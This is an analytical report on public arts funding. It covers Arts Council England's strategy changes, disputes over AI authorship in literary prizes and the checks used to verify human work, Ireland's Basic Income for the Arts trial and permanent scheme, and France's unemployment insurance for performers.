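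Evidence on class mostly concerns who works in the arts, not who wins grants. *Panic!* (Brook, O'Brien and Taylor, 2018) found that about 18% of people working in music, the performing arts and the visual arts came from working-class families, well below the share in the workforce as a whole. Arts Council England has better records on ethnicity and disability. According to its guidance, Black, Asian and ethnically diverse people, and disabled people, are under-represented among both the recipients of project grants and the people the projects reach.

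Applying is a barrier because it is unpaid work. In one round of Developing Your Creative Practice, a scheme that gives individuals up to £12,000, the council received 1,944 applications and funded 21%. If each application took three days, artists spent about fourteen days applying for every grant awarded. That is easier for someone with savings than for someone on a typical artist's income. Hodge puts the median at £12,500 a year for visual artists and £3,750 for disabled artists.

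### Let's Create and its critics

Arts Council England adopted a ten-year strategy, *Let's Create*, in 2020. Its three outcomes concerned people's own creativity, the cultural life of communities and the strength of the cultural sector. Its four investment principles were ambition and quality, dynamism, environmental responsibility, and inclusivity and relevance. Applicants to the council's funding portfolio had to explain how they would meet these principles.

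The first Arts Council aimed for "few, but roses", and Museums Association (2020) describes how the new strategy broke with this by recognising that "we can all be gardeners". Defenders of the change argue that a test of excellence isn't neutral, because judges most easily recognise the kinds of excellence they know. A panel that grew up with opera may see skill in a soprano and miss it in a carnival costume maker. Asking every applicant whom the work is for at least makes the panel consider who has been left out.

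Dawn Airey, who became the council's chair in 2026, took up this argument in her first public speech. She warned that racial inequality and discrimination persist in the cultural sector, according to the Museums Association's *New arts council chair pledges to grow investment in diverse-led organisations* (2026). Hodge also concluded that *Let's Create* had made both arts workers and audiences more diverse.

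The critic J.J. Charlesworth sees the same criteria as political conditions on artistic work. In ArtReview's *Imagine an Artworld Without State Funding*, he argues that the strategy promotes diversity and environmental goals while taking less interest in artistic value. His main example is Wigmore Hall, a London classical music venue, which decided to give up £344,000 a year in public funding from 2026 and raised a £10 million endowment. Its director blamed "onerous bureaucracy" for the decision. Charlesworth admits that private donors may also impose their tastes.

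Rosie Kay, a choreographer who co-founded the campaign group Freedom in the Arts, and her colleagues examined a random sample of 400 of the 2,369 project grants that the council made in 2025–26, worth £96.8 million in all. In spiked's *How arts funding is throttling creativity* (2026), she says she had expected a great deal of political activism and found very little. Instead, a substantial number of projects combined art with another purpose, such as literacy, wellbeing or community cohesion, and in others the art seemed mainly a way of delivering a social programme. She values such work but objects to treating a play about loneliness and a theatre project meant to reduce loneliness as the same kind of spending.

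A random sample of that size estimates a share to within about five percentage points, so sampling error is not the main weakness. Deciding which purpose of a project comes first is harder, and Kay says the published descriptions often give too little detail to tell. Another explanation, compatible with her argument, is that applicants knew staff would judge them on the difference they made to communities, so they had good reason to stress social benefits even where the art mattered most to them.

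Hodge's evidence suggests that the main problem was asking every organisation to meet all the goals, rather than the goals themselves. She or her team spoke to more than 700 people, who overwhelmingly supported the strategy's equality principles, yet many called the strategy a straitjacket. One organisation with a long record of working with young people had seen others start education programmes of very mixed quality because they felt they had to. Small museums filled in the same forms as large theatres. Larger organisations used arts funding to hire staff just to deal with applications, and smaller ones used it to pay consultants. People who talk to a review may be more dissatisfied than those who don't, but the council accepted that the strategy had at times constrained artists.

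### The new rules

In March 2026, UK ministers promised both more artform experts and more say for local people, and rejected the idea that access and excellence compete (*Government response to the recommendations from the independent review*). Two months later, Arts Council England replaced its flagship strategy, *Let's Create*, with an interim framework that aims to "support excellence, deliver for everybody and reach everywhere" (Harris, 2026, *Arts Council England abolishes beleaguered flagship strategy*).

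Applications for Arts Council England's 2028–33 National Portfolio opened on 20 October 2026 and close on 15 December, with decisions due in July 2027 (Museums Association, *Arts Council England opens applications for five-year National Portfolio*, 2026). Applicants fill in a shorter form and describe their plans in their own words. The council is also setting up 32 regional boards and surveying 20,000 people about the culture they want near them (Civil Society, *Arts Council unveils ‘simplified’ application process*).

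The council now says that its investment "in its totality" must meet the three aims. This answers the complaint about straitjackets, because a chamber music hall need not run a youth programme if other members of the portfolio do that well. But it moves more of the choice from the written criteria to the balancing stage. An applicant rejected under *Let's Create* could compare the bid with a list of requirements, whereas one rejected in 2027 may learn only that the portfolio already had enough of something, which is hard to check or dispute.

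Hodge also proposed that regional boards, with community representatives in the majority, decide on funding for all but the nationally significant organisations. The new boards will instead inform the decisions of the council, which has kept the final say.

### When the grant is most of an artist's income

Eligibility for arts funding can depend partly on an artist's record in the market. The Music Creators Growth Fund, which opened in October 2026, has £3 million for musicians, songwriters, DJs and producers, enough for 150 to 300 grants of £10,000 to £20,000. According to MusicRadar's *We could do more to realise the full potential of talented creators*, applicants need three years of active practice and earnings of £5,000 from music in at least one of the last three years. They also need professional support, such as a manager, label, publisher, agent or lawyer, or must explain why they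 work without it. Applicants must find a quarter of the budget in cash, and recipients cannot apply again for two years.

These rules are reasonable for a fund meant to help established musicians grow. Audiences and managers have already done some of the selection, so the council can spend less on judging, and beginners can apply elsewhere. But the rules all depend on a market for music. A songwriter who would once have earned her first £5,000 from background music for advertisements may never earn it if machines supply that music. Automation would then make her ineligible, however talented she is, and the money would go to a shrinking group of musicians who established themselves earlier.

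Hodge's proposed programme for individuals would favour artists from low-income backgrounds, under-represented groups and neglected areas, and would cover living costs as well as projects. The council plans a new service for individuals in 2027/28. If paid work disappears, entry rules like these will reach more of the people who need help, but judges will have less outside evidence of which artists are good.

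Organisations funded by the Arts Council now get about 20% of their revenue from it, according to a council survey cited by Charlesworth. Wigmore Hall could therefore refuse the conditions and carry on. The director of a community arts organisation told Hodge that she lost a third of her budget with about six months' notice. She found the loss traumatic but survived it, and even felt "liberated". An organisation that depended on the council for 80% of its income would probably have closed.

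Even at 20%, the conditions led more organisations to run hurried education programmes. If grants became most of an artist's income, Charlesworth's and Kay's complaint would become more serious, but so would the defenders' worry about narrow judges.

Mistakes would also do more harm. If each of n funders independently refuses a good artist with probability p, the chance that they all refuse her is pⁿ. At a refusal rate of 79%, as in the round of individual grants described above, five funders would all refuse her 31% of the time, and ten would do so 9% of the time. Real funders share tastes and read the same reviews, so the benefit of having several is smaller, but it grows if they choose in different ways, for example if one uses a panel, another buys finished books and a third draws lots.

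Thirty-two boards would give artists more chances of funding if each had its own budget, but not if they all advise one council. Separate budgets would also mean more paperwork for artists who already lose weeks to it. A shared application form, which Hodge suggested for the bodies that distribute lottery money, would let several boards consider the same application.

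## Checking that funded work is made by people

Arts funders used to be able to assume that people made the work they funded. Only a person could have devised the steps of a dance, for example. An applicant might plagiarise or hire a ghostwriter, but a person had still done the work.

A composer can now take a £20,000 grant, generate the score with AI in an afternoon and deliver something the panel likes. Listening more closely won't reveal this, since nearly everyone in Deezer's blind test failed to tell AI songs from a human one. The grant has still largely served its purpose if the fund exists to keep composers solvent, but it has failed if the fund exists to keep people composing. An AI developer who wanted dated, verified human work for training would also have been misled.

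### From spell-checking to full generation

A novelist can accept varying amounts of help from software. Her word processor might correct her spelling, or a chatbot might tell her that chapter three drags. She might ask it for ten endings and then write an eleventh herself. She might have it draft a chapter from her outline and rewrite most of the result, or have it draft the whole book and change the names. She might also type one sentence and publish what comes back. Few funders would object to the spelling correction or pay for a novel generated from one sentence, but no step between them is much bigger than the next.

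Dictation is one of the more harmless uses of software in writing, but it can still be hard to judge. Jamir Nazir, a Trinidadian writer, says he produced six or seven drafts of a short story with speech-to-text software on his phone, refining each sentence, according to ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta’s partnership with Commonwealth short story*. With plain dictation, the writer chooses the words and the software types them, and some disabled people can only write this way. Some newer programs also tidy the grammar and smooth the phrasing, so a user may not know how many of the final words are their own.

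Translated work is harder to judge. Suppose a Zimbabwean author writes a story in Shona and software translates it into English. The plot, characters and images are hers, but the software wrote every English sentence. Her story could not enter the 2027 Caine Prize for African Writing, which excludes AI translations, as Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026) reports. The Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) invites stories translated from any language and promises extra prize money to the translator if a translated story wins. Excluding machine translation protects human translators, who have already lost work to it, but disadvantages writers who cannot afford to hire one.

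The artist Jon Rafman made a body of work entirely from Google Street View screenshots. The cameras had no artistic purpose, and his contribution was to find and choose the pictures. In *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art*, Yavuz (2026) uses Rafman's example to argue that artists who steer AI image generators deserve the same recognition. A funder that accepts Rafman's work must accept that choosing can sometimes be making. But if all choosing counts, then picking the best of four generated pictures also counts.

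The US Copyright Office faces a similar problem, because it registers only works with a human author. It refused to register an image whose applicant, Stephen Thaler, named his own machine as the sole author, and the courts upheld the refusal. In a 2025 report on copyright and AI, the Office said that a person who uses AI as an aid can still be an author. It will protect human-written material that appears alongside AI output, a creative arrangement of that output, and a person's creative changes to it. It concluded that, with generally available tools, prompts alone do not give people enough control over the result to be its authors. For the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, it protected the text and the arrangement of the pages but not the individual AI-generated images.

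The Copyright Office can divide a work into protected and unprotected parts, but a funder must accept or reject the whole project, or at least decide which hours of labour to pay for. Copyright also requires only a little creativity, so a work could qualify even if a machine did most of it. Manitoba Film and Music's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* therefore requires an AI-assisted project to be fully copyrightable in Canada and the applicant to demonstrate human authorship and control.

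### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Foundation, funded by Commonwealth governments, runs an annual competition for unpublished short fiction that is free to enter. Judges do not know who wrote the entries, and at least seven people read each winning story. Five regional winners receive £2,500 each and the overall winner receives £5,000.

On 12 May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* published the regional winners. The writer and researcher Nabeel Qureshi pointed to passages in Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove", the Caribbean winner, that he thought were typical of ChatGPT. The more damaging evidence came from Pangram, an AI detection program. Jenna Russell, a research scientist at Pangram, said that no winning story from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written but that three of the five from 2026 did, according to Scroll.in. The program rated Nazir's story and one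 by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta as wholly AI-written, and one by Sharon Aruparayil of India as 88% AI-written. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera 2026) points out that nobody had asked the writers for permission to scan their stories.

The writers rejected the accusations. In a statement of 19 May, in the Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026), the director-general, Razmi Farook, said that all the shortlisted writers had personally stated that they used no AI. She said the Foundation did not use detectors because putting unpublished work through them raised problems of consent and ownership, and that the prize had to operate on "the principle of trust" until a reliable method existed. Her argument about consent and ownership was sound for the thousands of unpublished entries but weaker for five stories that anyone could already read online.

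Trusting the writers did not satisfy the critics, and the Foundation spent a month investigating. It interviewed all five regional winners about how they had worked and examined their drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, still without using a detector. Aruparayil, who handed over such material, told a reporter that her story had "only human hands and eyes on it", according to The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*. On 22 June, the Commonwealth Foundation announced in its *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that it was satisfied AI had not written any of the winning stories.

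*Granta*'s board still decided to stop taking part in outside publishing partnerships, citing the magazine's editorial integrity, but it kept the stories on its website. On 30 June the judges named Nazir the overall winner, chosen from 7,806 entries according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize* (2026). The Foundation has since put off opening the 2027 competition until January while it rewrites the entry rules.

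### What each check can establish

The Foundation relied on declarations and drafts, while its critics used a detector. Funders have other options, but none covers every kind of art.

| Check | What it can establish | Known errors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | That the artist made a promise, which gives a funder grounds to reclaim money | Unmeasured | Dishonest applicants can sign it too |
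| Drafts, file history and interviews | That the work developed over time in the artist's hands | Unmeasured | Some artists keep no drafts, and a cheat can fake them |
| AI detector | That finished text resembles AI output | From near zero to over half of human texts, depending on the tool and the writers | It provides no evidence of how anyone worked |
| Certification label | That the maker signed up to a scheme's rules | Unmeasured | Usually rests on a declaration |
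| Provenance metadata | Which device or program made a file, and some later edits | Unmeasured for art grants | Files easily lose it, and its absence means little |
| Live performance | That a person can perform the work | Close to none for the performance | It leaves open who composed the work |

Of these methods, only AI detectors have been tested much. In 2023 Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated. Pangram, a later detector, is much better. Most studies of it have found no false positives among non-native writers, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026).

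Even a small error rate matters when a competition scans every entry. If 5% of the Commonwealth prize's 7,806 entrants had used AI, and a detector wrongly flagged one human story in a hundred, it would flag about 390 writers who had used AI and 74 who had not. Roughly one accusation in six would be false. If it wrongly flagged only one human story in ten thousand, about one innocent writer would be accused.

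The pattern across years is harder to dismiss than any single score, because if Pangram mistook Caribbean or African English for AI writing, it should have flagged some earlier winners as well. *The Atlantic* made this argument in October 2026 about Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe, whose story "The Blue Fighter" had just won the Caine Prize. Pangram rated almost all of the story as AI-written and all 25 previous winners as human. But people's prose may be changing as they read more AI text and use more writing software, so a detector tested on older human writing could make more mistakes on new work.

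The Caine Prize responded by interviewing Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and by hiring an independent forensic investigator to examine his files. According to the prize's *Press* page, the investigator found four Word documents with up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and the publisher's records showed the story developing between April and June 2025. The prize found no evidence of AI use and upheld the award on 11 November. Records like these make an accusation much less plausible, particularly when the author can explain why a scene changed. They cannot rule out all AI use, because a writer could talk a plot through with a chatbot and then type every word herself.

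Labels and metadata give weaker assurance. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, lets authors print a "Human Authored" mark on a book after they attest that a person wrote it. Cameras and editing programs can attach a signed record, called Content Credentials, that shows how an image file was made. This helps photographers far more than poets, because a poem's text file is the same whether the poet wrote it or copied it from a chatbot. Live performance offers the strongest proof with the least paperwork, at least for dancers, actors and musicians, but it doesn't show whether a person wrote the piece being performed.

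### Funders' written rules

Telefilm Canada, the federal film funder, has one of the clearest tests. Its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Projects* (2025), in force since 17 November 2025, excludes projects created primarily by AI. It requires people in the key creative roles to use enough talent and judgment "to be recognized as the author" of their contribution. It allows writing aids, storyboard generators, AI special effects and accessibility tools. Applicants disclose their use of AI when they apply and again when they finish, and Telefilm plans to publish combined figures.

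The Caine Prize sets a much stricter limit on AI use. Its 2027 entrants may use spelling and grammar tools but not AI-generated text, even if they have rewritten it. Publishers must make an AI declaration for every story, and the prize needs the writer's consent before running an AI detector. A story that began as a chatbot's draft would be ineligible however much its author changed it, but a film script written the same way might satisfy Telefilm.

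Other public funders mostly ask applicants to be open about using AI. The BFI, which distributes lottery money for film in the United Kingdom, does not prohibit AI, but it asks on its forms about AI in both the project and the application, and recipients must report any AI they introduce later. Creative New Zealand's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* says that using AI will not disadvantage an applicant, and urges extra care with Māori and Pacific arts. Murphy's *AI Technologies and Emerging Forms of Creative Practice* explains that Arts Council England does not define "art" or "artist". The council has judged projects that use AI by the same criteria as any others.

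Using AI in an application is a separate matter from using it in the work, since a dancer who lets a chatbot write her form may still make every step herself. Arts Council England told applicants in June 2025 to use AI "cautiously", and its staff, not AI, assess the bids (Museums Association's *Use generative AI cautiously in funding bids, ACE warns* (2025)). The National Lottery Community Fund won't reject a bid for using AI but warns that the output is often weaker than it looks, according to Arts Professional's *National Lottery Community Fund and ACE 'not opposed to AI-drafted funding applications'*. Art Fund's *Using AI to apply for a grant or funding* notes that AI lets some people apply who otherwise couldn't because they lack time or expertise or have an access need.

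There is little evidence that such bids are straining panels. Arts Council England has noticed that AI can make applications sound alike, and the BFI warns that similar bids are less likely to stand out, but neither has shown that its assessors are overwhelmed. The round of Developing Your Creative Practice described earlier had 1,944 applications and about 408 grants. If such bids doubled the number of applications and the budget stayed the same, assessors would have twice as much to read and the success rate would fall from 21% to 10.5%.

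### Artists who use AI deliberately

Some public money already goes to art projects that use AI or only discuss it. Murphy counted 194 such projects among Arts Council England's grants between April 2019 and March 2025. They were worth £3.988 million in total, a small sum at roughly £665,000 a year, and included 88 grants, worth £900,000, for individuals to develop AI skills.

BRAID, a British programme on responsible AI, is offering about seven commissions of £8,000 to £12,000 for the 2027 Edinburgh festivals, with money from the publicly funded Arts and Humanities Research Council. Artists may work in any medium, with or without AI (BRAID UK, *Creative Commissions*). The Serpentine Gallery in London has given four artists £10,000 each to study how AI is changing culture, though Harris (2026) reports in *Four artists explore AI's effect on culture* that a private philanthropic organisation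 backs the scheme.

Yavuz objects to a sharp division between human artists and artists who use AI. He argues that people have always made art with tools, including tools with ugly origins. The photographer Richard Mosse, for example, took portraits of fighters in eastern Congo on infrared film that the US military had developed to detect camouflage. AI can produce pictures without care or craft, but so can a camera on auto-focus. McLennan (2026), in *It's Getting Expensive to Prove You're a Human Artist*, compares AI with auto-tune, computer-generated film effects and Photoshop, and complains that the Commonwealth inquiry focused more on how the stories were made than on which was best.

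This is a good argument against treating AI art as worthless. It is weaker against a fund that exists to keep people making culture, because such a fund has to ration its money and can reject work without denying that it is art. An auto-tuned song still needs a singer, and this kind of fund can reasonably ask what is left for a person to do. Rafman's long search through Street View would pass that test, and so would many of Murphy's 194 projects. A blanket ban would exclude them, along with artists who show the public how AI systems go wrong.

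### False accusations and the cost of proof

People can go on believing a wrong accusation after someone has been cleared. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still believe the Pangram score, and that anyone who disputes such a score looks opposed to technology. The organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, dropped a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien from their longlist after an investigation into AI use, although he denied using AI.

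Many of the writers accused in 2026 are Black, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls the pattern racism. The better detectors may not share the bias of the 2023 ones, but the choice of whose work to scan can still be unfair. If journalists mainly check the winners of prizes for African and Commonwealth writing, most of the writers wrongly flagged will be African or Commonwealth writers.

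Proving authorship is also harder for people with less money. Kundizeza had four Word files, and the prize's organisers were willing to hire a forensic investigator. A poet who writes in notebooks or on a borrowed laptop may have no timestamped record. McLennan calls such documentation an uneven tax on artists. He adds that artists who use AI have a reason to hide it, because an AI label puts audiences off. Strict penalties for admitting minor uses would give them more reason to do so.

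Funders can reduce this burden by checking fewer people and paying for the checks. If each of the 1,944 applicants for those individual grants spent half a day assembling proof of authorship, they would give up 972 unpaid days in total. Checking only the 408 winners would take 204 days, and a random tenth of the winners would take about 20, which a funder could afford. An interview and a look through their notebooks would be enough for most of those checked.

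## Paying artists an income in Ireland and elsewhere

Funders could avoid much of this checking by paying artists a regular income and leaving them to decide what to make. Ireland did this for 2,000 people between 2022 and 2026, compared them with a group who did not receive the income, and then made the scheme permanent. France and the Netherlands had already tried schemes that tied an artist's income to paid jobs or to finished artworks.

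### The Irish trial

In September 2020 Ireland's culture minister, Catherine Martin, set up a taskforce to help the arts recover from the pandemic. Its first recommendation was a three-year trial of a basic income, according to the Basic Income Earth Network's *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot* (2025). The network promotes regular cash payments to everyone, without a means test or work requirement. The Irish version was much narrower and went only to some people in the arts.

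Feldkircher and O'Donnell (2024), who worked for the department that ran the scheme, describe its eligibility rules in *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)*. Applicants had to show that their work met the definition of art in Irish law and upload two pieces of evidence, such as proof of earnings, membership of a professional body or a press review. Even two rejected grant applications counted. Lighting and costume designers could apply as "creative arts workers", and recent trainees had a separate stream. Nobody judged the quality of applicants' work. More than 9,000 people applied in spring 2022, and 8,206 were eligible.

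The department drew 3,000 of them at random. The accountancy firm EY oversaw the draw, according to a ministerial answer to the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament (2023). Two thousand people were to receive €325 a week, taxed as earnings from self-employment. The other thousand formed a control group and received only €650 a year for completing surveys. Some people turned down their places, so the department drew replacements and ended up with 2,000 recipients and 997 controls. Payments began in October 2022, backdated to August, and ran until February 2026. Both groups answered more than 80 questions every six months about their work, money and health.

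Feldkircher and O’Donnell compared the change among recipients with the change in the control group, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, recipients worked 8.4 hours a week outside the arts in October 2022 and 6.4 hours a year later, a fall of 2 hours. The control group went from 9.6 to 10.3 hours, a rise of 0.7. The estimated effect of the payment is −2 − 0.7 = −2.7 hours a week. This assumes that, without the payment, recipients' hours would have changed by the same amount as the control group's.

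The table gives the main results. Its second-year figures come from the same team's later report, as summarised in Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025) and RTÉ's *Minister publishes latest report on Basic Income for the Arts*.

| Outcome for recipients, compared with controls | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on creative practice | Almost 8 more | 11 more |
| Of which, making work | 3.5 more | 5.3 more |
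| Chance of having completed a new work in six months | 7.7 points higher | 14 points higher |
| Number of works completed | 3.6 more | 3.9 more |
| Monthly spending on their practice | €550 more | €250 more |
| Unable to afford two or more basic items | 33%, against 54% | 30%, against 50% |
| Felt depressed or downhearted in the past four weeks | 62%, against 74% | 54%, against 75% |
| Able to live on arts work alone | Over a third, against under a quarter | 31%, against 22% |

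Part of the gap in hours opened because the control group spent less time making work as the trial went on. The share of that group who had done no arts work in the previous six months rose from 6% to 13.5% in two years, while among recipients it stayed between 4% and 5.5%. Creatives Unite puts the payment's effect on this share at 6 percentage points, or about 120 of the 2,000 recipients. Most artists in the control group kept working without the payment, so it mainly increased how much work artists made and had less effect on whether they made any.

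About 30% of recipients still could not afford two or more basic items, such as a warm coat or adequate heating, nearly twice the rate in the general population. The Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts* reports that the payment had no effect on unpaid work, commission prices, artists' residencies or the likelihood of applying for arts grants. The results for unpaid work and prices are somewhat surprising, because one might expect artists with a steady income to refuse unpaid jobs or hold out for better fees.

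The Irish government's *Recipients of Basic Income for the Arts share their experiences* reports on the sociologist Jenny Dagg's interviews with more than 50 recipients. Many said that having time to experiment and fail had improved their work. They also found it hard that other applicants had received nothing, and worried about keeping their careers going once the money stopped.

### The return of €1.39 per euro

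Irish ministers often cite the consultancy Alma Economics' calculation that society gained €1.39 for every €1 invested in the trial. The Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* gives the yearly amounts behind this figure. The totals, in 2025 prices, are as follows.

| Item | € million |
|---|---|
| Total spending on the scheme | 114.3 |
| Less tax revenue | −35.7 |
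| Less savings on welfare benefits | −6.5 |
| **Net cost** | **72.0** |
| Improved wellbeing of recipients | 79.9 |
| Cultural value for audiences | 16.9 |
| Extra earnings from the arts | 21.8 |
| Lost earnings from other work | −19.2 |
| Tax on the change in earnings | 0.9 |
| **Total benefits** | **100.4** |

The return is €1.39 per €1 (100.4 divided by 72.0). Wellbeing makes up about 80% of the benefits, and without it the return falls to about €0.28 per €1.

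The wellbeing figure amounts to about €13,300 a year for each recipient, compared with a payment of €16,900. Economists often value a gain in wellbeing as the extra income that would raise a person's reported life satisfaction by the same amount. British Treasury guidance values a one-point gain on a scale from 0 to 10, lasting a year, at around £13,000 in 2019 prices. Irish recipients gained more than half a point in the first year, so a sum of this size is not unreasonable, but nobody receives it as money. The state recovered about 37 cents of each euro it spent, through tax and lower welfare payments. Big Issue, a British magazine, wrongly reported that artists had returned the €1.39 "through taxes and revenue".

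Cash would probably also make cleaners and carers who are short of money happier, so the wellbeing gain is mainly an argument for giving money to people who need it. The benefit that depends on the recipients being artists is the €16.9 million for audiences, or about €0.24 per €1. The consultants based this figure on what people are willing to pay to take part in culture. The estimate covers only the years of the trial, so it leaves out any benefit to readers in 2045 from a novel written in 2024.

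The earnings figures are less certain. The same press release says that recipients earned over €500 a month more from the arts than they otherwise would have, but its table implies only about €300. If the higher figure is right, the return is somewhat above €1.39.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

In *What happens when you give artists free money?*, Sanders and Piggott (2026), who run trials of cash payments at King's College London, praise the random selection and the very low drop-out. After a year, 99.25% of recipients and 96.8% of controls remained, which they attribute partly to paying people to complete the surveys. Their main criticism is that the department measured wellbeing and work but not education, homelessness, use of health services or involvement in crime, which matter to people in poverty.

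For a scheme meant to support culture, the bigger omission is that the surveys counted finished works without judging their quality. A song could count for as much as a novel, so people who work in short forms could account for most of the 3.9 extra pieces. Judges could have compared works from the two groups without knowing which artists had received the money. Individual judges often disagree, as the experiments with grant reviewers showed, but their disagreements would largely cancel out over several hundred works.

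The department also relied on self-reported data. Feldkircher and O'Donnell acknowledge that participants had an incentive to give answers that would keep the scheme going. Recipients could overstate their gains and controls could overstate their hardship, and both would make the scheme look more beneficial. Tax and welfare records could help check income, but there are no such records of hours spent painting.

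Drop-out was a bigger problem before the trial began than during it. Only 27 people refused the payment, while 408 refused to join the control group, or about 29% of those offered a place. Busy and successful artists may have been more likely to refuse the control group, which would leave it with worse prospects than the recipients. Comparing how each group changed over time corrects for a fixed difference between them, but not for a difference in how their careers were already changing. When Feldkircher and O'Donnell adjusted for education, experience, disability and some other factors, the effect on people's ability to live from arts work fell from just over 9 points to 7.5.

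People already knew whether they had won the draw when they took the first survey. If relief had lifted the recipients' mood by then, the trial understates how much the payment helped them. But if losing the draw led people in the control group to give up painting, the payment would look more effective than it was. The new scheme avoids the first problem by requiring every applicant to complete the survey before selection.

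These flaws could account for some of the difference in wellbeing, but they are unlikely to account for eleven hours a week. A similar programme in New York State, which gave 2,400 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months, also increased the time artists spent on their art. *Testing the empirical validity of the work preference labor supply model* (2026) compares them with similar artists outside the programme and finds that they did 3.9 more hours of arts work a week and 2.4 fewer hours of other work.

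Irish recipients earned more from the arts, whereas the New York study found that recipients earned less both in the arts and elsewhere. AM 920 The Answer's *We studied what happened when financially struggling artists received $1,000 a month* puts the total fall at about $11,600 a year, almost as much as the payment, though artists' incomes vary too much to be sure of it. Another study of the New York programme, described in WashU's *Guaranteed income improved artists’ finances, innovation*, found no reduction in other income.

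The lost earnings matter less than the extra hours if the aim is for people to go on making art, but they matter a great deal if the payment is supposed to be a step towards a self-supporting career. The trial cannot show what would happen if customers turned to machines, because Irish artists still had customers for the work they made in their extra time. The payment would not replace the income from those customers. It equals about 23 hours' pay a week at Ireland's 2026 minimum wage, and RTÉ's *How Basic Income for the Arts scheme is a win for all* points out that artists report being unable to live on it alone.

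### A permanent scheme with temporary places

The Irish government announced in October 2025 that the scheme would become permanent, and published its terms the following February in *Minister O’Donovan announces the New Basic Income for the Arts scheme* (2026). The scheme again offers 2,000 places at €325 a week, the same rate as in 2022 despite inflation. An artist can hold a place for three years in any six, and the money tapers off over three months at the end. Nialler9, an Irish music site, calls it a "rotating artist grant". If 10,000 artists kept applying for the 2,000 places, each would be paid for an average of three years in fifteen.

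The Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application* sets tighter entry rules than the trial did. Applicants need three proofs of professional practice instead of two, and at least two must come from Ireland. Grants, royalties, gallery representation and published credits all count, but rejected grant applications no longer do. Up to 100 places go to people who graduated in 2024 or 2025. Artists must prove every year that they are still practising, or they lose the payment and may have to repay it. The department publishes recipients' names, which it kept private during the trial. It also disqualifies anyone who uses AI to fill in the form or produce the proofs, whereas Arts Council England only advises applicants to use AI cautiously.

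The draw is random, but the list of accepted proofs determines who can enter it. The Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026* (2026) gives examples of people who cannot, including someone drafting a first book and someone who paints in their spare time and sells at local markets. Most of the proofs show that a publisher, gallery, festival or public funder has already accepted the artist. If private commissions became scarce, more applicants would have to rely on proofs from public funders. The arts council's panels would then have a large say in who could enter, although the lottery was designed to select artists without them.

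More than 10,000 people applied to Ireland's new Basic Income for the Arts scheme between 15 April and 12 May 2026. Loughlin (2026) reported in *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a 'shambles'* that 780 were told in mid-October that they had been accepted, and another 450 in November. In *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts*, Baker (2026) put the total at 1,247 by 4 December. Baker, who campaigns for a universal basic income, thinks the new scheme is more restrictive and bureaucratic than the trial.

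Of the applicants the department ruled ineligible, 166 had appealed. It had rejected 150 appeals and was still considering the other 16, and it will fill the remaining 753 places once it has decided them. *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that rejected applicants called the process "maddening" and said it lacked transparency. The department has promised to make the first payments before the end of 2026 and backdate them to September, but it is unclear whether any money had reached artists by early December. People who were in the trial have had to manage without payments since theirs stopped in February.

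### Need, merit or chance

The Irish government kept selecting recipients at random even though most respondents to its consultation preferred other methods. The government's *Public consultation confirms overwhelming support* reports that 47% favoured selection by economic need, 37.5% by track record or artistic merit, and 14% by chance. It also reports that 97% wanted a permanent scheme.

More than 17,000 people responded. They are a different group from the applicants, who numbered just over 9,000 in 2022 and more than 10,000 in 2026. The respondents included over 7,600 members of the public, over 7,400 artists who were not receiving the payment and almost three-quarters of the artists who were receiving it. They chose to take part, so the percentages describe interested people and not the Irish public as a whole. The median respondent thought support should last five years, but the average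 was twelve because some wanted it to last for most of a career.

Selecting artists by need would send more of the money to those who cannot afford heating. But it would require a means test, and an artist who began to sell more work could lose her place. Selecting them by merit would bring back peer panels, with their disagreements and long forms. The department defends the draw as the fairest way to choose when it cannot pay everyone.

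Automation would weaken the case for choosing artists by need. Need distinguishes between artists fairly well when some earn a good living and others can't afford a coat. If most artists lost their clients, nearly all would qualify, and the department would still have to turn most of them down, choosing by merit or at random.

### France: insurance between jobs

French performers and stage technicians often work for many employers a year, on contracts that may last only a day. France's unemployment insurance has special rules for them, which began with film technicians in the 1930s and were extended to performers in the 1960s. A musician who has worked at least 507 hours in the past twelve months, or about fourteen and a half weeks at the legal 35 hours, can claim a daily allowance for days without work in the following year. A fee for one performance counts as 12 hours, so 43 performances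 are enough. Her allowance depends on her previous pay and hours, and she can qualify again every year as long as employers hire her.

Under France's special rules for performers and technicians, theatres, festivals and film companies decide who qualifies by giving people work. There is no judging panel, lottery or fixed number of places, which makes the cost hard to control. In the early 2010s the rules paid out roughly €1.3 billion a year, while the performers, technicians and their employers paid in about a quarter of a billion. France's national audit office repeatedly criticised the deficit of around €1 billion, which other workers and employers covered through their contributions.

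The deficit overstates what France would save by abolishing the special rules for performers and technicians, because many of them would still be entitled to ordinary unemployment benefit. Unédic, which manages the insurance, estimated in 2014 that moving them to the general rules would save about €320 million a year. The sociologist Pierre-Michel Menger has argued that the system also encourages employers to offer shorter contracts, because they know the insurance will support workers between jobs. Cutting it back is politically difficult. When the government backed tighter rules in 2003, striking performers and technicians forced the cancellation of the Avignon theatre festival.

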